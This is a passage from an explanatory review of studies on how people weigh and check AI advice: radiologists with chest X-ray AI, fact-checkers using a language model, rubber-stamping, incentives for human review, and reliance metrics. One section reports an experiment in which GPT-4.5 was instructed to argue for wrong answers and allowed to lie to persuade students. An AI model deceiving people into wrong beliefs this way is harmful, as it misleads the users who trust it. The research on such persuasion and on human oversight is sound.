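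The case for automation neglect is weaker than the case for double counting. Radiologists may use a probability slider in their own way, so a reported "10%" might mean 3% in practice. When the researchers corrected the unassisted estimates for this, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologists' own evidence, so radiologists underweighted both and hardly favored their own. The model with double counting still fit best. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and it assumes that radiologists' reported probabilities reflect everything they noticed that also affected the AI's output.

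The claim that the AI was more accurate than most radiologists also depends on the reference standard. When the standard was the average of the other participants' estimates, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. That standard probably favors the participants, who may share habits that the Mount Sinai specialists don't. Still, some of the apparent underweighting could reflect a disagreement between two groups of experts. AI assistance did not improve average accuracy under either standard.

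### When overlap makes an AI unhelpful

If double counting is the problem, an AI's usefulness as an adviser depends on how much of its information the person already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this idea mathematically. In the model, the person and the AI each draw on some of the sources in a shared pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

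For example, suppose the base rate is 10% and each piece of evidence doubles the odds. A doctor and an AI each have four pieces of evidence, three of which are the same. Each alone would estimate 64%. Together they have five different pieces, which justify an estimate of 78%. A doctor who counts the three shared pieces twice will reach 97%.

In the model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of its new information minus the harm from combining it badly. What happens as the AI improves depends on the overlap:

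- With low overlap, even a weak AI helps the person. As the AI gets better, it eventually does best alone.
- With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse. A better one helps, and a better one still does best alone.
- With high overlap, the person never does best with the AI's advice. The best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

Automation eventually becomes the better choice in all three cases because the AI keeps improving while the person keeps making the same mistake. Amin and colleagues conclude that teaching people to use AI well would delay when that happens. Their model includes only double counting, so it leaves out the underweighting that reduced the error in the X-ray example.

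### Differences between radiologists

The AI made 48% of the radiologists more accurate on the two main findings, but a hospital that wanted to give it only to those who would benefit would find it hard to identify them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analyzed data on 140 of the radiologists across 15 diagnostic tasks. They found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited.

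Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used all 227 radiologists and had more success with a different characteristic, calibration. This is how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. For example, a radiologist who is right 90% of the time but 97% confident on average has a gap of 7 points.

Martin counted how often the radiologists' yes-or-no judgments on 15 findings matched those of the specialists. They matched 90.1% of the time without the AI and 90.6% with it. Both rates are much higher than the radiologists' 73% success rate for treatment decisions on the two main findings, partly because many of the 15 are rare and easy to rule out. Less accurate radiologists and better-calibrated ones gained more from the AI, but these patterns appeared only when Martin considered both traits together. The gain was 0.69 points smaller for each standard deviation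 of extra accuracy among radiologists with similar calibration, and 0.49 points larger for each standard deviation of better calibration among those with similar accuracy.

Calibration alone predicted nothing, though it makes sense that radiologists who know how often they are wrong would make better use of help. Neither association was statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists that approximates the one Yu and colleagues used. Martin had not registered the analysis in advance and had also co-authored the earlier experiment with lay participants that first found the pattern. A hospital couldn't yet use calibration to decide who should see the AI's predictions.

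### Sending each case to the radiologist or the AI

A hospital could instead decide case by case whether to assign an X-ray to a radiologist alone, the AI alone or a radiologist with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to do this based on the AI's prediction. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and the AI at nothing, and they varied the cost of a missed finding. This analysis uses the radiologists' actual performance in each condition, so it doesn't depend on the updating equation.

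If radiologists were ideal reasoners, those involved in a case would always see the AI's prediction, because it is free and couldn't make their decisions worse. The AI alone would decide the cases in which a radiologist was unlikely to change the answer.

For the real radiologists, the best policy sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI. When the AI predicted a probability close to zero, its prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best without seeing its prediction.

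For airspace opacity, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed finding cost less than $100. If a missed finding cost enough, radiologists would be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. The policy with the fewest costly errors would also save about $4.90 of the $10 per patient spent when radiologists read everything unaided. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, has since argued in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol that radiologists and AI should have clearly separate roles. In RSNA (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, he described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

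The result may not apply in hospitals today. CheXpert dates from 2019 and uses only the image. An AI that also used the clinical history would remove much of the radiologists' advantage, but its information would overlap more with theirs. The analysis covers each finding separately, whereas an actual X-ray can show several. Accuracy was measured as agreement with five specialists, because many chest findings have no definitive test and doctors order the available tests only for some patients.

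The radiologists were also reading old cases, with no patient waiting for the result. Their accuracy was similar to that of the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, and a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the findings. Lack of practice might explain them, since the experiment gave the radiologists no feedback on their readings, though about 60% had used AI tools before. A radiologist who spent months with one tool and learned what affects its output might stop double counting.

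### Fact-checkers with a language model

The same three-way choice arises outside medicine. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) studied fact-checking, where the person and the AI had less information in common. In the first stage, 1,501 US adults judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw an estimate of the probability that each statement was true from GPT-4o, a language model that had no web access. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match the actual share of true statements, and they told participants so.

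Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, and the AI alone would have classified 73.3% correctly. Participants did better than the AI when it was uncertain. For example, when the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. But whenever the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave a 50% chance, yet they still didn't fully follow the AI. The reduced effort did only modest harm, mostly on statements that the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true. On those, it made a participant's own evidence about 3 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer.

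In a version of the radiologists' equation, the fact-checkers' weights were 0.8 for the AI's evidence and 1.6 for their own. This is also automation neglect, because they gave the AI less weight than themselves, but it came from giving themselves far too much weight, whereas the radiologists gave the AI far too little. Of the statements that the fact-checkers called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers calculated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would add only 0.1. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment with AI recommendations, also found that people gave the AI less weight when they were more confident in their own initial view.

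Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. That would fit the national security professionals who discounted advice from any source. But the two experiments differ in many ways besides the participants' expertise, and the corrected weights of 0.60 and 0.64 cast doubt on whether the radiologists distrusted the AI in particular.

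Unlike the radiologists, the fact-checkers clearly benefited from seeing the AI's predictions. In a second stage with 2,000 new participants, accuracy was 68.9% without the predictions and 72.3% with them. This is plausibly because the fact-checkers' own assessments overlapped less with the AI's. The two were only weakly correlated once the researchers accounted for whether the statement was true, so participants had little shared information to count twice.

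Yet even here, showing people the AI's predictions barely improved accuracy once the AI was deciding the cases in which it was confident. When people judged only the remaining statements, overall accuracy was 74.7% without its predictions and 74.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers also estimated what would happen with a better AI, assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of statements correctly when it could search the web. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Some of the remaining errors were due to the official answers. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that answer wrong or ambiguous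 in 12.

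## Overreliance and rubber-stamping

A person can give an AI's predictions too little weight and still check them too little. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues underweighted the AI's predictions, but they also spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident. Checking less makes sense if the AI is nearly always right, but it also makes people less likely to catch its occasional errors.

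Automation bias, complacency and rubber-stamping can all lead to overreliance. Automation bias is giving the AI's evidence too much weight. A radiologist with this bias may study a scan carefully, see nothing wrong, and still report the tumor that the AI marked. Complacency is monitoring the AI too little, usually because it has been reliable so far. A complacent radiologist only glances at the scans the AI cleared and can miss a tumor that a proper look would have revealed. A radiologist who is rubber-stamping doesn't look at the scans at all, so the approval adds no evidence that the AI is right.

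The distinction affects which remedy will work. Learning the AI's error rate may help someone with automation bias weigh its findings properly, but it does little for someone who isn't looking at the scan. Many researchers use "automation bias" for all of these behaviors and for the wrong answers themselves, so a published "automation bias rate" is often a count of mistakes regardless of their cause.

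### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose an AI is right in 99% of cases. A reviewer who catches every error will approve about 99% of its output, and one who examines nothing will approve 100%. A hospital that looked at 100 cases could easily fail to tell the two reviewers apart, because there is a 37% chance that the AI makes no errors in those cases, in which case both approve everything.

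A lower approval rate isn't proof of care either. If the AI is 99% accurate, a reviewer who rejects one output in a hundred at random has the same approval rate as a perfect reviewer but catches only about 1% of the errors. Even an approval rate above the AI's accuracy, as in Kottler's example, proves only that the reviewer approved some wrong results. The radiologist may have examined every scan carefully and been unable to see the errors.

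Planted errors are better evidence of rubber-stamping. If a hospital slips five known errors into a reviewer's work and the reviewer approves all five, a likely explanation is that the reviewer didn't examine them. Someone who examined every case and caught 60% of such errors would miss all five only about one time in a hundred. The test works better with errors the reviewer would almost always notice when working alone, because a reviewer who accepts a subtle error may have examined it and been convinced.

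Review time is useful evidence of rubber-stamping mainly when it is extremely short. Nobody can read a 30-page contract in ten seconds, so approving it that fast is rubber-stamping. A moderate drop in reading time is ambiguous, because people also get faster with practice and sensibly hurry through easy cases.

A reviewer who looks again at a case and one who simply defers to the AI can end up with the same rating, but their own accounts can help distinguish them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When the residents changed their rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater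 trust in the AI.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40 (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023).

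| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the wrongly labeled mammograms. The middle column also shows some underreliance. When the suggestion was right, radiologists in all three groups still chose the wrong category nearly a fifth of the time, which means they rejected correct advice.

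The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated the 12 difficult ones without it, and some of the mistakes may have been their own. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes that comparison on a much smaller scale. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI's findings. For scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, the last result is weak evidence that experience prevents this effect.

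In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a real AI and its natural errors. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumor cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

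In 67 of the 560 assisted answers, the experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and gave up a right answer in 38. Rosbach and colleagues therefore report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 out of 560). The denominator includes all the cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate at which wrong advice misled experts who had been right must be higher than 7%.

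The AI still made the estimates more accurate on average. Without the countdown, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with it from 15.3 to 12.2. Average accuracy could improve despite the 38 lost answers because a small change near 25% can reverse a decision, while a large correction further away may not. There were 19 lost answers with the countdown and 19 without, but the experts' average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without.

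It isn't clear that these experts had automation bias in the sense of giving the AI too much weight. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Those weights would be about right for an independent adviser as accurate as the expert. Some of the 38 changes may also be ordinary variation, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice and nobody repeated the task without the AI.

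There is less evidence about clinicians who receive wrong advice from language models. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians who gave up right answers had recorded them before seeing CORA's advice, so we know that the advice came before the mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a trial in which radiology residents received deliberately wrong risk estimates for breast images, along with an explicit interpretation. An answer counted as automation bias if it matched the wrong suggestion, so the count can include residents who would have made the same mistake without advice.

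### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether people stop listening to an adviser that is wrong every time. Students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then compared how often students accepted its answer in the fifth.

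In the third experiment, the fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The model always argued for the wrong answer.

| The model's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded when students had learned the right answers | Persuaded when they had not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When students learned the right answer after each conversation, they became much less willing to follow a model that had misled them. Without that feedback, the model's record made no statistically significant difference to their willingness to follow it. Jones and colleagues also found that trust started high and fell only when students learned of mistakes. This fits older experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people became less willing to use a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes.

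The students exchanged messages with the model and thought about its arguments, so they were not rubber-stamping, but the arguments came from the source they were trying to judge. A one-line hint with no reasons persuaded 17% of students, compared with 42% after a conversation. Reading an AI's explanation is therefore a poor substitute for independent evidence, at least when the AI is arguing for a set answer.

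The results are weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes, because a model instructed to persuade may defend a wrong answer more skillfully than one that makes an error while helping. The questions were also so hard that students working alone got only about half of them right, which is no better than guessing. They therefore had some reason to listen to a fluent adviser, even on questions where they felt sure.

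### Experiments with too many errors

Researchers studying wrong advice need enough of it to measure, so they often make the AI much less accurate than a real one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice for this reason and because the AI was simulated. The review still regards that experiment as providing the clearest estimate of the effect.

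The effect of overreliance on overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. The inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's label was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. If those two rates held at any AI error rate, they would rate 61.7% of mammograms correctly with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, and 78.5% with one that was wrong 2% of the time. The second figure is only 1.2 percentage points below what they would achieve with an AI that was never wrong.

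However, the two rates probably wouldn't hold. People who notice frequent errors may become more careful, so an experiment full of errors could understate how readily they accept a rare one. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. An AI often fails on difficult cases, which the person might also have got wrong, whereas researchers can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy case that the person would have got right. These experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can sway experts, and they allow comparisons between groups of readers, but they don't show how often wrong advice sways experts in a clinic.

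Experiments that use a real AI can still be unrealistic. In the pathology experiment, about half of the AI's outputs contained substantial errors, partly because many of the images came from different collections than its training data. The frequency of disease can also be unrealistic. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied how radiologists respond to a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer, a far higher share than in routine screening.

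### Why people check less as the AI improves

Checking is worthwhile only if it might find an error. Suppose a reviewer gets a $50 bonus for each right result. Checking a result takes effort the reviewer values at $1 and corrects 60% of errors. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises the chance of a right result by 6 percentage points, which is worth $3. The gain shrinks as the AI gets more accurate.

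| AI's error rate | Expected gain from checking | Does the reviewer check? | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.00 | Yes | 4% |
| 5% | $1.50 | Yes | 2% |
| 3% | $0.90 | No | 3% |
| 1% | $0.30 | No | 1% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 3%, the reviewer stops checking and the final results get worse. This happens even though the reviewer isn't biased or lazy and knows exactly how good the AI is. Further improvement in the AI makes up for the loss, since an AI with a 1% error rate does better alone than any of the earlier combinations of AI and reviewer.

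*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) derives a similar threshold in a more general model. The worker puts in full effort until the AI's reliability reaches 1 − *γ*/*β*, where *γ* is the cost of a unit of effort and *β* is what that effort produces when it is needed. If effort costs a fifth of what it produces, the threshold is 80%. Effort drops suddenly beyond the threshold, and output falls.

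*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that small differences between workers can also have large effects near the threshold. In the table, the reviewer stops checking when the AI errs in 3% of cases. At that error rate, a colleague who catches 70% of errors instead of 60% would expect to gain $1.05 and would keep checking.

Mistaken beliefs make the problem worse. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases but the reviewer thinks it's 2%. Checking then seems worth only 60 cents, so the reviewer stops checking and 5% of the final results are wrong, compared with 4% under the older AI, which erred twice as often. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that overrating an AI can have this effect over a certain range of capability. Underrating it only slows the improvement.

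In their model, though, a better AI always raises total output if workers judge it accurately, because workers use the time they save to complete more projects. Whether less checking is a loss therefore depends on what people do instead and how much harm the remaining errors do.

### What it costs to keep people checking

An employer could respond by paying more for correct results. With the same $1 cost and 60% detection rate, the bonus must exceed 1/(0.6 × the AI's error rate) dollars. That is about $17 when the AI errs in 10% of cases and $167 when it errs in 1%.

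Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they argue that although careful human review of a more reliable AI would produce the best results, an organization might rationally limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures without human review, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

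The bonus is expensive because the employer pays it mostly for results the AI would have got right anyway. At a 1% error rate, the employer would pay about $166 per case, and checking would prevent six errors per 1,000 cases. Each prevented error would cost almost $28,000 in bonuses, although the effort needed to catch it is worth only $167.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem is more general. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as one divided by the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes, such as a prize for a high score over many cases, may slow the growth. But under any scheme that bases pay only on accuracy, the expected payment still increases without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

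These results assume that pay can't be negative. In the simple example, a fine of $167 for each wrong result would motivate checking just as well as the bonus, and a reviewer who checked would lose only about 67 cents per case on average. But few people would accept a job with large fines for errors they had tried to find. The models also leave out professional pride and concern for patients, which can make a doctor check a scan without any bonus.

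Yin and colleagues instead propose paying reviewers to catch planted errors. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and the reviewer gets a bonus only for catching it, the bonus must exceed about $33, however accurate the AI is, and the employer pays about $1 per case. The planted errors must look like natural ones, or reviewers will learn to recognize them and ignore everything else.

It also helps if people can predict where the AI will fail. Suppose an AI is 99% accurate and all its errors fall within an identifiable tenth of cases. Its error rate in those cases is 10%, and a $17 bonus on them is enough. In an interview covered in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon described knowing when to let the AI take a task as a skill separate from reviewing or correcting its work.

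### Recruiters with a better AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the experiment most often cited as evidence that a better AI makes its users careless. Collins (2024) describes and criticizes it in *Human-AI collaboration*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Some worked alone, some had an AI that was about 75% accurate, and some had one that was about 85% accurate. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application.

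Recruiters with the better AI did not clearly make worse decisions than those with the weaker one. By Collins's reading of the results, recruiters were right in 72.3% of cases working alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Those with the weaker AI did significantly better only on a measure that took account of their confidence, and that difference was only just significant.

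Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, but they rejected too many of its correct recommendations rather than rubber-stamping them all. If they had simply accepted every recommendation, they would have been right in about 85% of cases. They were right in 74.4%, so they must have overridden correct recommendations in at least 10% of all cases.

Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the difference in behavior. Dell'Acqua told one group that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that its AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted more to those words than to the accuracy figures of 85% and 75%. An experiment that varied the wording and the accuracy separately could settle this.

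### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even reviewers who keep checking may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Naito (2026) reports in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on the limits of human review, that earlier research found reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate number of them.

Part of this is a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose a reviewer notices an odd detail that is 20 times as common in wrong outputs as in right ones. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, the output is 69% likely to be wrong. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, the output is only 17% likely to be wrong. A reviewer who looks equally carefully in both cases and rejects whatever is probably wrong will reject the first output and approve the second. To catch errors like the second, the reviewer would have to act on weaker suspicions and accept more false alarms.

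This makes the $167 bonus too low, because the calculation assumed that a check always catches 60% of errors. If a check catches only 30% of them when the AI errs in just 1% of cases, the bonus has to exceed $333.

Workload also affects how carefully people review. Naito cites evidence that when a promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average. An employer who expects people to review more cases because the AI is accurate may reduce the quality of review in the same way.

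### The legal risk of disagreeing

Fear of blame can be a reason to agree with an AI as well as a reason to check its work. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, who gave mock jurors malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the problem.

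The jurors may have been fair. If an AI flagged a bleed that was really there, that is some evidence that a careful radiologist could have seen it. The evidence is weaker if the AI often raises false alarms, and fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate.

In both cases, the radiologist had dismissed a warning that turned out to be right. A radiologist who wants to avoid that risk has a reason to act on the AI's warnings but no similar reason to trust it when it finds nothing wrong. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans and examinations to protect themselves. If they followed up nearly every warning, a hospital couldn't tell whether they agreed with the AI or were afraid to overrule it.

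Fear of liability can also lead people to reject good advice. The senior support staff in Allen and Choudhury's experiment rejected correct suggestions partly because they expected to be blamed for any damage if they followed them. The radiologists in the mock trials, by contrast, faced blame for ignoring the AI. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking an AI's results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, which would give doctors a reason to check whether or not they ended up agreeing with the AI. But double-checking takes time, and many hospitals use AI to save time.

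## Appropriate reliance, judged by the case or by the policy

The mock jurors who sided against the radiologist knew that the AI's warning had turned out to be right, which the radiologist did not know when dismissing it. Researchers who score people's reliance on AI have to choose whether to judge a decision by how it turned out or by what the person knew at the time.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish two ways to judge whether reliance is appropriate. "Outcome-graded" reliance is judged by the case, and is appropriate if the person followed advice that turned out to be right or rejected advice that turned out to be wrong. "Strategy-graded" reliance is judged by the policy, and is appropriate if the person made the best choice given what they could know at the time. Fok and Weld argue for judging by the policy.

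### What the person could know

One of their objections to judging by the case is that nobody can tell whether reliance was appropriate until the result is in. A patient who goes to the best doctor and has bad luck hasn't chosen badly. Another is that identical cases can get opposite grades. Suppose the AI predicts that neither of two borrowers with identical loan applications will default, but one does. Judged by the case, a lender who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, despite having no way to tell the applications apart.

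The difficulty with the policy standard is deciding what information to take into account. If people know only the past accuracy of the AI and of themselves, their best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate. If they can also see features of the case, they may do better. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually right but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. The AI's answer can also help. Someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its positive findings and examine only the negative ones.

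The invented table of 1,000 cases can illustrate this. The person and the AI disagree in 220 cases, of which the AI is right in 160 and the person in 60. Suppose that the cases are scans and that the disagreements divide as follows:

| | AI right | Person right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blurred scans** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Clear scans** | 150 | 20 | 170 |

A radiologist who knows only the AI's overall record should follow it every time, which gives 900 right answers. One who knows the AI does badly on blurred scans should follow it only on the clear ones, which gives 740 + 150 + 40 = 930. If both accept the same wrong answer on a blurred scan, only the radiologist who knew about the weakness is at fault under the policy standard.

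Judged case by case, even the better-informed radiologist makes 30 mistakes, rejecting right advice on 10 blurred scans and accepting wrong advice on 20 clear ones. If nothing else distinguishes those scans from the others, no policy could have avoided these mistakes without causing more.

Fok and Weld warn that the results may get worse if people misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's. A standard based on people's own estimates would excuse someone who rejected all advice out of overconfidence, so it makes more sense to judge people by the evidence available to them. It is still debatable what evidence was available to, for example, the support staff in Allen and Choudhury's experiment, who each used the tool on only four tickets.

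### Scoring each case

In most experiments, researchers still judge reliance by the case, because doing so requires only the person's answers, the AI's answers and an answer key. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 compared only the AI's advice and the person's final answer with the key.

Under this method, overreliance includes cases in which the AI only confirmed the person's wrong answer, which can be misleading. Someone who settles each of the 220 disagreements by tossing a coin will, on average, end up wrong in 70 of the 100 cases where the AI was wrong (40 where both were wrong from the start and 30 where the coin picked the AI's answer). They will also end up wrong in 80 of the 900 cases where the AI was right. The method therefore gives 70% overreliance and 9% underreliance, although the coin favors neither side.

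Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this by recording the person's first answer and leaving out every case in which the AI agrees with it. Ten of the 22 experiments use their two measures, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out as follows:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = ΣCAIR / ΣCA

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = ΣCSR / ΣIA

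- CA counts the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
- CAIR counts those in which the person then changed to the right answer.
- IA counts the cases in which the first answer was right and the AI was wrong.
- CSR counts those in which the person then kept the right answer.

The underreliance rate is 100% minus RAIR, and the overreliance rate is 100% minus RSR. In the invented table, CA is 160 and IA is 60.

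| Person | RAIR | RSR | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0% | 100% | 800 |
| Tosses a coin in every disagreement | 50% | 50% | 850 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 900 |
| Follows the AI except on blurred scans | 94% | 67% | 930 |
| Always picks the right answer | 100% | 100% | 960 |

The person who always follows the AI has an overreliance rate of 100%, because they give up their right answer in all 60 cases where they had one and the AI was wrong. Yet they get 50 more answers right than the coin tosser, whose overreliance rate is 50%. RAIR and RSR average 50% for both of them and for the person who never follows the AI. This average is misleading because right advice is more common than wrong advice, so each percentage point of RAIR adds 1.6 right answers here, while each point of RSR adds 0.6.

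A high RAIR shows that the person accepted good advice, but they may have accepted all of the AI's advice. A high RSR could likewise come from stubbornness. If someone accepts a random share of the AI's answers, their RAIR and RSR add up to about 100%, whatever that share is, so a sum well above 100% is evidence that they can tell good advice from bad. The dermatology physicians who worked with CORA had a sum of 129% (64.3% plus 64.6%), so they had some ability to do this.

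The physicians' RAIR and RSR were not high enough to make their final answers more accurate than CORA's alone. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if the combination of RAIR and RSR makes the final answers more accurate than either the person's or the AI's own. With an RSR of 64.6%, the physicians would have needed a RAIR of about 82% to meet that standard.

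Reporting both measures can also reveal a side effect that one measure alone would miss. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, but lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. This pattern would fit if examples made people accept more advice, both correct and incorrect. The ranges are too wide to tell whether people also got better or worse at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice.

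Good scores on both measures don't guarantee good results. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let them see exactly when it is right, so both have nearly perfect reliance. But Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake is 50% accurate, so with the AI's help Avery is right in 82% of cases and Blake in 55%.

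### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Judging by the case can also lead to contradictory advice. Suppose a person accepts the AI's answer in a random 90% of the cases where they disagree. They get 740 + 144 + 6 = 890 answers right, which is 10 fewer than the AI alone, so it seems they should follow it more. But they accept wrong advice 54 times and reject right advice only 16 times, so it seems they should follow it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that this contradiction has appeared in published experiments.

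Their solution is to separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They compare the person's result, *B*, with three others:

- *R*₀, the baseline, is the result of always following whichever of the person and the AI is more accurate.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the best expected result for an ideal reasoner who sees the case and both answers and picks one of the two.
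- *R*ₘ is the best expected result for an ideal reasoner who has to take the AI's answer in the same share of disagreements as the person did.

The two kinds of loss are then:

Reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Both losses are divided by the most that choosing between the person's answer and the AI's could add to the better party's result.

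In the invented table, *R*₀ is 900. If we assume for now that the ideal reasoner can tell who is right in every disagreement, *R* is 960. The coin tosser takes the AI's answer in 110 of the 220 disagreements. An ideal reasoner limited to taking the AI's answer 110 times would do so only where the AI was right and would keep all 60 correct first answers, for a total of 740 + 110 + 60 = 910. The coin tosser therefore loses 50 correct answers by following the AI too rarely and 60 more by following it in the wrong cases.

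| Person | Right answers (*B*) | Best at the same rate (*R*ₘ) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 900 | 900 | 60 answers (100%) | 0 |
| Accepts a random 90% | 890 | 922 | 38 answers (63%) | 32 answers (53%) |
| Accepts a random 73% | 873 | 960 | 0 | 87 answers (145%) |
| Tosses a coin | 850 | 910 | 50 answers (83%) | 60 answers (100%) |

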